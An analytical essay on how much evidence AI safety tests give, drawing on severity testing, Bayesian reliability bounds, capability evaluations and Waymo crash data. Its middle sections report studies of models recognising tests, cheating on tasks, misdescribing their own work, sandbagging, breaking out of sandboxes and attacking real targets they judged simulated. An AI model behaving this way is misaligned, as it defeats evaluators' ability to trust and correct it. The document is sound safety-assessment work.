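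Her objection seems right for safety claims. A regulator learns little from hearing that "the assistant is safe" has survived criticism better than any rival claim if the criticism consisted of ten easy tasks.

Popper left the gap because he wanted to do without induction, and saying that a test would probably catch a fault means generalising from the systems people have tried it on to one they haven't. Mayo's chapter *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018) treats a test's ability to uncover mistakes as a real property of the test, which people can investigate and improve. Someone who accepts this can still refuse to assign a probability to the claim that a system is safe, but must accept probabilities for how tests perform.

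AI evaluators already do some of this investigating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

The AI company Anthropic had to do something similar after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of model runs, which found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others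 as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the scan would find others. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse on other kinds of incident.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can be severe only if an unsafe system would behave in it much as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesels failed this condition because engineers had programmed them to behave differently in tests. A language model may also fail it, because it can often detect from a task's wording and setting that the task is probably a test.

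AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

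A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure whether suspicion affected behaviour by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review transcripts of its behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

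The direction is not obvious, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real might behave worse. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity task AISI had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

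A failure is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested, because the model has shown that it will do the harmful thing in at least some circumstances. But a pass is weaker evidence of safety to the extent that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour.

peralice (2026) measured that improvement in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

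The effect on severity is large. If runs are independent, a model that cheats 34% of the time has a 1.6% chance of getting through ten runs without cheating, while one that cheats 7% of the time has a 48% chance. Ten clean runs would therefore be fairly severe evidence against cheating at the higher rate but only weak evidence against cheating at the lower one.

The author calls the result very tentative. It came from a couple of days' work on a single, rather artificial task, using the line that had looked most promising in earlier experiments. On most of the author's other traps, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated. The grading program marked a few runs as cheating, which at first looked like grading errors, but closer inspection showed something just as worrying: the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also took improper shortcuts on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable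 flaws but wasn't built as a trap.

Better test results can therefore be hard to interpret. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Improved training could produce a drop like this, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. More clean results of the same sort would not show which explanation is right, because both predict them. Running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, could distinguish between them.

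### Weak effort and narrow coverage

A system passes a test for a dangerous capability by failing at the task. It may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Such a test is severe only if a capable system would have succeeded under those conditions.

The tasks must also be hard enough. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit and that it would need to develop more hard ones. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on past trends and information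 from Anthropic.

METR also had just ten business days of access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, and ran only a few evaluations itself. It based its assessment mainly on trends in earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one programming task and Anthropic's answers to its questions. One task can be good evidence that a model can do something, but it is much poorer evidence that the model can't do other things, since a model may be bad at one task and excellent at the next. METR acknowledged these limits and pointed readers to a later assessment based on far more of Anthropic's internal information.

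A model might also do badly on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had seen no evidence that they did so spontaneously. These findings date from the start of 2026, before the models discussed here. If a system can underperform deliberately, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the tested ability unless the testers have some other reason to think it was trying.

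### A shared cause limits what any number of tests can show

Weak tests can add up to strong evidence if an unsafe system's results on them are independent. Suppose a company runs 50 tests, each with a miss rate of 0.9. An unsafe system's chance of passing them all is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a safe system always passes, then passing all 50 tests is 194 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, which raises a prior probability of safety of 0.5 to 0.995.

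Now suppose that one unsafe system in five recognises tests of this kind and behaves well in all of them. The other four in five behave as before. The miss rate for the whole set becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^50 = 0.204

The clean record is now only 4.9 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Adding tests shrinks the second term but not the first, so this ratio can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety can therefore never rise above 5/6, or about 0.83.

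| Tests passed | Probability of safety if results are independent | Probability of safety if one unsafe system in five recognises the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.830 |
| 200 | more than 0.999999 | 0.833 |

Kovařík and colleagues' calculation for the coding assistant is vulnerable in the same way. After 1,000 passed tests, it put the odds that the assistant was unsafe at 1 to 23,000. If one in five unsafe assistants recognises the tests, the odds are 1 to 5.

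Recognition is only one possible shared cause. The arithmetic would be the same if a fifth of unsafe assistants had a fault that appeared only in a programming language the tests left out, or if a fifth wrote a kind of security hole that the checking program could not detect.

The company cannot learn this share from the clean record, since every system in the share would have produced one. Yet the share limits how much the record can prove. To get from a prior of 50% to 99.9%, the company needs grounds for thinking that fewer than about one unsafe system in 1,000 would pass for a shared reason. The figures on Mythos 5.2 don't supply such grounds. The 43% is a proportion of one model's transcripts, not of unsafe models. The drop in cheating from 34% to 7% concerns one task, and the model still did not always behave well on it when told about the benchmark.

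Reporting severity instead of a probability leaves the same problem. Fifty tests of this kind have high severity against ordinary faults but none against a system that recognises the tests.

### Training and choosing until the tests pass

A company can unintentionally make its tests less severe by using them to guide development. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried different kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

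Two models could therefore get the same excellent score and deserve different amounts of trust. A good score suggests that a model learned something general if its training looked nothing like the test. But if the training closely resembled the test, a model that had learned only its training cases would score just as well.

A related problem arises when developers choose among the many versions of a model, called checkpoints, that they save during training. If a developer runs the same tests on all of them and releases one that passes, the released model is certain to have a clean record. It may be safe, but it may also have passed by luck, have learned to handle only the tested cases, or be hiding a fault. The published results would look the same whichever is true.

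Testing several checkpoints and keeping one that passes makes the test less severe, by an amount that depends on how the checkpoints are related. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, and that a safe one always passes, while an unsafe one has an independent 10% chance of passing. If all 20 are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

If each checkpoint independently has an even chance of being safe, one chosen because it passed has about a 91% chance of being safe, the same as if the company had made and tested only one. But suppose the training method makes either all 20 safe or all 20 unsafe, again with even odds. If the company then reports only that it has a checkpoint that passed, the probability that this checkpoint is safe is 1/(1 + 0.88), or 53%. The other 19 results would almost certainly show whether the checkpoints are safe, because any failure among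 them would mean that the method produces unsafe systems.

Checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so they are probably closer to the second case. A safety case should therefore state how many checkpoints the company tested, which tests they failed and what the company changed afterwards.

Suppose a model is repaired after failing a safety test. The repair is equally likely to have removed the fault or to have only taught the model to handle the tested cases. The model will pass the same tests either way, so passing them leaves the probability of safety at 50%, even if there are a million of them.

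Tests that the developers hold back until the end and use only once are much better in this respect. Writing new tests after each repair also helps, because the model cannot have learned those exact cases. But if the developers continue until their testers can find nothing more, they are still selecting for a model whose faults those particular testers cannot find. Records of earlier checkpoints can provide some reassurance, because a less capable version might well hide its faults clumsily before the model becomes good at it.

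### Whether severity adds anything to a miss rate

For a single test and a single kind of fault, a Bayesian can rightly object that severity is just 1 minus the miss rate, which Bayes' theorem already takes into account. The two approaches differ when "unsafe" covers several kinds of fault. The Bayesian averages their miss rates, giving more weight to the more probable faults, whereas someone following Mayo requires a low miss rate for each kind of fault before saying that the tests are evidence against it.

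For the 50 tests, the Bayesian enters the average of 0.204 and gets a probability of safety of 0.83. Mayo's follower says that the tests are good evidence against ordinary faults but none against the possibility that the system recognises tests. Both are correct. The second statement is useful to a reviewer who has no idea whether 20% or 2% of systems recognise tests, but the reviewer can't tell from it how worried to be.

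The harder dispute is about how testers decide when to stop. Mayo quotes the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had published invented data. The committee listed "continuing to repeat an experiment until it works as desired" among violations of the basic rule that facts against a hypothesis must have at least an equal chance of emerging. Mayo agrees, and says that agreement with a favourite claim is "bad evidence, no test" if it is that easy to find.

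Suppose two companies each test an assistant on 300 tasks, and both get 300 clean results on the first attempt. The first company planned to stop there whatever happened. If there was a failure, the second planned to try once more with 300 new tasks and report only a clean set. An assistant that fails on 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of producing a clean report under the first plan and almost a 10% chance under the second. If severity belongs to the whole procedure, the second company's test was less severe. But a Bayesian who has both complete logs and the same prior for each assistant gives them the same probability of safety, because a given assistant would be equally likely to produce those 300 results under either plan.

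The Bayesian answer is appealing because nobody ran the second set of tasks, so those tasks can't have revealed anything about the assistant. If the company had needed the second attempt, its log would contain a failure, and the Bayesian would have counted it.

However, a regulator may not see the complete log. If the second company sends only a clean set of 300 results, the regulator cannot tell whether they came from the first attempt or the second. The relevant figure is then the probability that a faulty assistant would produce such a report, which is almost 10%. A careful Bayesian uses this figure too. The 53% for the selected checkpoint also came from applying Bayes' theorem to what the company chose to report. Much of what people object to in selective testing is therefore a Bayesian error as well as a failure of severity.

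The remaining disagreement is about complete logs. A regulator deciding whether to allow second attempts should know that allowing them would nearly double the number of such faulty assistants that pass, and severity reflects this increase. But if a complete log contains no second attempt, it is hard to see why the company's unused plan for one should count against this particular assistant.

Mayo would not accept this division of labour, because she thinks a claim's plausibility matters little compared with whether the claim would have been unlikely to pass its tests if it were false. She also argues that Bayesians cannot reject a hypothesis outright unless they add a rule, such as rejecting any hypothesis whose probability falls low enough, and that they would have to show that following the rule rarely leads to error. The same demand seems fair for a rule of deploying any system whose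 probability of safety is above some threshold. The company can defend each posterior separately, but a regulator will still want to know how often the rule lets unsafe systems through.

### Why a different test is worth more than another similar one

Keynes and Popper both valued varied tests, and the example of the 50 tests shows why they were right, whether passed tests measure probability or corroboration. About 98% of the unsafe systems that pass all 50 recognise tests. These systems would also pass a fifty-first test of the same kind, so passing it would hardly raise the probability of safety. For the same reason, it would not be a severe test for the main remaining way a system could be unsafe, which is that it recognises tests.

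Suppose the company instead inspects the system's internal workings, using a method that catches half of all unsafe systems, whether or not they recognise tests. Even this mediocre check cuts the overall miss rate from 0.204 to 0.102, which raises the probability of safety from 0.83 to 0.91. No number of extra tests of the first kind could raise it above 0.833.

Tests differ in the relevant way if they would catch different unsafe systems. An unsafe system that recognises an artificial format can pass fifty tasks that share it, even if each task uses a different programming language. The ordinary programming task in peralice's work was useful because it did not look like a trap.

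Bolder claims also allow more varied tests. Mayo, like Popper, values them because they give testers more chances to find a flaw. Testers can check the claim "The assistant writes secure code" only by examining its code. If the company also explains why the code is secure, for example by claiming that the assistant identifies every point where outside data enters a program, testers can check that explanation by examining the assistant's reasoning, its internal states and its reviews of other people's code.

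Safety cases for AI already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. They draw on experience with earlier models, on training processes that the company designed adversarially, on the way it trained the models in question, and on its alignment assessment of them. Four arguments are not necessarily four independent ones. A model that recognises tests could undermine the assessment, and also the argument from earlier models if their good record came largely from similar tests. It would pose less of a threat to an argument about how the training works. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, so a reviewer should check how many of the four arguments would survive if it were. (Such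 a specific reason for doubt is a defeater.)

Evidence can also come from different stages in a system's life. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how people can audit a model before deployment, monitor it in operation and investigate incidents afterwards. A model that behaves well in an audit because it recognises that it is being audited may still be caught misbehaving when it is doing real work.

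Monitors may be getting worse at catching what tests miss. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's undesirable actions are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the same growth in ability helps a model both recognise tests and evade monitors, then tests and monitors can fail for the same reason, and a safety case cannot simply multiply their miss rates.

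Evidence that nobody planned to collect has already changed one company's risk assessment. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

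## What zero failures show about a failure rate

A test record with no failures most directly supports the claim that the coding assistant's failure rate is below a stated figure. This inference assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that testers notice every failure, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

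A program can have a failure rate even though a design fault makes it fail on the same input every time. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can predict which inputs the program will receive, so its failures occur unpredictably. Engineers call failures caused by design faults "systematic" to distinguish them from the random failures of worn-out hardware. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds this distinction very misleading, because "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure, and assessors need probabilities in both cases.

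### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant fails on a proportion p of tasks. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows, so a long clean record would be surprising from an assistant with a high failure rate. By the usual convention, a result is surprising enough if its probability is at most 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

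For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 passes. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Conversely, n tests with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate below | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
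|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The company's 1,000 tests therefore support a rate below about 0.003, which would still allow up to 30 vulnerable outputs in 10,000 uses. The company would need ten times as many tests to claim a rate ten times lower. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would take only about 50% more tests.

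### Three meanings of 0.95

Three methods attach almost the same number to the claim that the failure rate is below 0.003:

- The confidence level is 1 − 0.997^1000, or 0.9504.
- The severity with which the claim has passed, in Mayo's sense, is also 1 − 0.997^1000, or 0.9504.
- The posterior probability of the claim, starting from a uniform prior, is 1 − 0.997^1001, or 0.9506.

The confidence level describes the testing procedure. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain its classical meaning, which is that software with a failure rate worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. If a hundred companies tested assistants with failure rates of 0.003 or more, we should expect at most five of the assistants to pass every test. We can't infer from this what share of all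 the assistants that pass have failure rates that high.

Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, use ravens to illustrate confidence. If ten ravens are observed and all are black, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of black ravens is 0.69 to 1. If 1,000 are observed and all are black, it is 0.996 to 1. The rule of three would give a lower limit of 0.997 for 1,000 ravens, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while their interval allows 2.5% on each. The interval includes 1, so the observations do not refute "all ravens are black", but it always includes slightly lower proportions too.

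Testers usually fix a confidence level in advance and calculate a bound on the failure rate. Mayo uses the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from a claim and calculating how severely the tests probed it. The same 1,000 passes give a severity of 0.95 for the claim that the failure rate is below 0.003, but only 0.63 for the claim that it is below 0.001.

Only the posterior is a probability that this assistant's failure rate is below 0.003. It nearly equals the other two figures because a uniform prior has the same effect as one extra passed test. With other priors, the posterior can differ more from those figures.

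| What the company believed before the tests | Confidence level | Severity | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Every factor of ten between 1 and 1 in a million is equally likely | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 99% of such assistants fail on 1 task in 200, and 1% fail on 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

A follower of Popper can report the confidence level or the severity without giving any hypothesis a probability. For this reason, Lee and Pawitan recommend confidence as a measure of corroboration that meets Popper's demands. But the confidence level and the severity stay the same in the last row, where the company has excellent reasons to distrust its assistant. In that case, a reader who took "95% confidence" to mean a 95% chance that the assistant is good enough would be badly wrong.

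Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, such as surviving the next year, instead of a bound on a parameter. They add that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs, which seems a fair guide to when the choice matters. For a modest claim about an ordinary product, the 0.95 is about right on any reading, but it still helps to specify the intended reading in the safety case.

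### Calling a dangerous capability absent

AI companies also test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon. A single success shows that the model has the capability, but it is less clear how many unsuccessful attempts would show that the model lacks it.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a statistical test. Evaluators choose a threshold rate, run independent trials, and count how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task. They conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be unlikely at the threshold rate. When the model never succeeds, the test gives the same zero-failure bound.

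They applied their tests to published evaluations. Several widely cited ones had reported that a model lacked a capability, but were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning they had too few trials to have a good chance of establishing that conclusion. For example, if the threshold is a success rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 trials without a success give only 10% confidence that the rate is lower, and since that is the best possible result, 100 trials cannot give 95% confidence.

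Good systems can also fail a strict test by bad luck. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a threshold of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 2,995 tests. If the company decided in advance to allow one failure, the assistant's chance of being accepted would rise from 74% to 92%, but the company would need 4,742 tests for the same 95% confidence.

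Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After each trial, the evaluators compare how likely the results so far would be at the threshold rate and at some lower, acceptable rate. They stop once the results are sufficiently more likely at one rate than at the other. In the example with 4,742 tests, evaluators using a sequential plan with about the same error rates would accept an assistant after roughly 3,230 clean results, or 32% fewer tests.

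Sequential testing can shorten a plan that allows for a failure, because testing can stop early if none occurs. It still takes at least 2,995 tasks to pass an assistant, because any plan that accepts a shorter clean record would also pass more than 5% of assistants that fail an average of once in 1,000 tasks.

Evaluators who test for many capabilities at once need more trials for each. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and the evaluators run a separate test for each with a 5% risk of error. If the results are independent, they have a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one capability below the threshold. The Bonferroni correction, one of those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% risk allowed for each test by ten. Each capability then needs 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995.

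Calling a capability "absent" overstates what these tests can establish. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tries 10,000 times should expect ten successes. The rate also depends on how the model is prompted and what tools it has, and somebody may later find better ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is compatible with the statistics, which bound how often the model succeeds under the evaluators' methods, but it limits what policymakers can safely infer from them.

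### When one result depends on the last

Multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is correct only if the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao describe how software can fail in clusters, when a sequence of similar inputs passes through a region where the program doesn't work. Such a program may pass a long test without entering that region, even if its average failure rate is high.

To study such cases they use a model with two quantities: the failure rate p, and the probability λ that one failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of a clean record is then

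(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

If λ equals p, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. The table gives the probability that a system with a failure rate of 0.003 passes 1,000 tests.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Probability of 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.003 (independent) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.997 |

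In the last row, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so 1,000 tests reveal no more than one.

Assessors usually don't know λ, so Salako and Zhao prove how low the posterior could be given an assessor's stated doubt about independence. If the company starts from a uniform prior and thinks there is a 1% chance that failures cluster, the worst-case posterior probability that the failure rate is below 0.003 drops from 0.95 to 0.09. The drop is this large partly because the uniform prior gives rates below 0.003 a probability of only 0.003, which is much smaller than the 1% chance of a bad system that passes anyway. If the company had good grounds for putting half its prior probability on a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same doubt would lower the posterior by only about two percentage points.

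The company can reduce this form of dependence by starting every coding task in a fresh session and choosing the tasks independently. Salako and Zhao note that assuming independence is reasonable when the software and its surroundings effectively reset between demands. Independence is harder to achieve when an agent carries notes from one task to the next, because one bad note could cause failures in many later tasks.

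### Very low failure rates

Some industries need failure rates that seem far too low to establish in practice with the rule of three. The best-known target is a rate below 1 in a billion flight-hours for catastrophic failures of an aircraft system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is reasonable, because even at that rate a given system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

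They calculate what clean operation can show if the assessor starts out ignorant. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is the continuous version of Laplace's result for long runs, and it gives an even chance that a failure-free record will double in length. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, engineers would need to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could make up for a shorter record, but as Ladkin warned, the assessor would need to be nearly that confident before the tests begin.

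Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion using classical statistics. For a system to fail on no more than 1 in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because testers find the frequent faults first and the remaining ones take longer to appear. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

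Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure at a rate of one in a billion. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. A coding assistant comes much closer to qualifying, because a company can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for users. Running the three million test tasks needed for a bound of 1 in a million may be expensive, but it will not take centuries.

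When large numbers of tests are easy to run, other doubts matter more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written 20 years after they submitted the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Assessors then have to ask whether they can trust the testing equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company's checking program overlooks a kind of security hole that appears in one task in 1,000. That possibility alone gives the next task a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, ten times the bound that three million clean tests seemed to establish.

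The lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with showing that the limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand, but the two replied in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed limit, and that claiming the same one for every system would be absurd. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, going from 1 in 10 million per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station to 1 in a billion for that of a newly proposed British reactor.

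### A record from the road

Real use avoids several weaknesses of testing, because the tasks come from actual users and there is no test for the system to recognise. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes one of the largest records of real use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The company estimates that average human drivers would have been in about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

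Three places had no failures, so the rule of three applies. The table compares the resulting 95% upper bounds with Waymo's figures for human drivers, all per million miles.

| Area | Millions of miles with no serious-injury crash | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The published difference from human drivers is −100% in every row, but the evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. In Los Angeles, the upper bound on the crash rate is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, average human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none, so the absence of serious crashes there does not rule out a rate higher than theirs.

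Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about them. To show with 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles, it would need to drive about 300 million miles without one.

Waymo's record covers many versions of its software and hardware, so it supports a claim about their average but is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. The company replies that pooling is normal in vehicle-safety research and that dividing the miles would leave too little data for each version. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's effect on road safety so far, but a safety case for a new release needs some further reason to think the release is at least as good as its predecessors. Waymo itself relies on its safety case, rather than this record, to decide whether a release is safe enough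 to deploy. The comparison also excludes freeways.

An operating record also accumulates only after deployment, while the public bears the risk. A company that wants to make a claim about the failure rate before then has to add other evidence to its tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know more than the test results. They may have analysed the design, proved part of it correct, or built similar products before. A full Bayesian calculation requires them to express this knowledge as a prior over every possible failure rate. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that experts can do this. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts see comparatively few products and hardly ever learn their true failure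 rates.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior and assumes the worst case for the rest. Strigini and Povyakalo's version requires only one number, the prior probability c that the system is free of faults. This is a lump of prior probability like Jeffreys's, but the assessor doesn't have to specify how the remaining 1 − c is spread over failure rates above zero.

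1. The assessors choose what they want to predict. Here it is the probability of surviving the next m demands, given that the system has survived n.
2. They replace any spread of possible failure rates for a faulty system with a single rate q, chosen so that the system is just as likely to pass the n tests. This always makes the prediction worse or leaves it the same. With a spread of rates, the systems that survive testing tend to be the better ones, which improves the outlook. With a single rate, there are no better ones to select.
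3. The probability of surviving the next m demands is now

   [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n]

4. They find the value of q that makes this as small as possible and report the result.

The most damaging value of q, the failure rate of a faulty system, is low enough for the system to have passed the tests but high enough for it to fail afterwards. If q is close to 1, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record practically proves that there is no fault. If q is close to zero, even a faulty system will hardly ever fail in future.

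Suppose the company is 90% confident that the coding assistant is flawless before its 1,000 clean tests. For the next 1,000 demands, the worst q is about 1 in 1,400, and the assistant's chance of handling them all without a failure is at least 0.974. For the next 10,000, the worst q is about 1 in 4,000, and the chance is at least 0.927. The table also gives these minimums for other starting levels of confidence.

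| Prior probability of being flawless | Next 1,000 demands | Next 10,000 demands | All future demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the future is as long as the past, the minimum simplifies to 2√c / (1 + √c), whatever the number of tests. As the future gets longer, the minimum falls towards c, so the tests raise it by less.

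Assuming so little gives a much more pessimistic result than using a full prior. If the company again puts 0.9 on "flawless" but spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates, it calculates about a 1 in 18,000 chance of failure in the next 1,000 demands. The conservative method allows for a chance of 1 in 38. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of the even spread deceptive, because a few clean results are enough to rule out the very high failure rates it includes and produce a great deal of confidence.

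### Adding more beliefs

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of the problem. Assessors can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and give each range a probability, without specifying how that probability is spread within the range. If there have been no failures, the worst case puts all of a range's probability at a single point, as close as possible to the most damaging rate. This is the top end of a range below that rate and the bottom end of a range above it.

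Suppose the company keeps its 0.9 probability that the assistant is flawless but can also justify a probability of 0.09 that it has a fault that appears in at most 1 task in 100,000, leaving 0.01 for anything worse. The guaranteed chance of no failures then rises from 0.974 to 0.997 over the next 1,000 demands, and from 0.927 to 0.984 over the next 10,000. The extra belief reduces the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands more than sevenfold, so an argument that any remaining fault must be rare can help more than another batch of tests.

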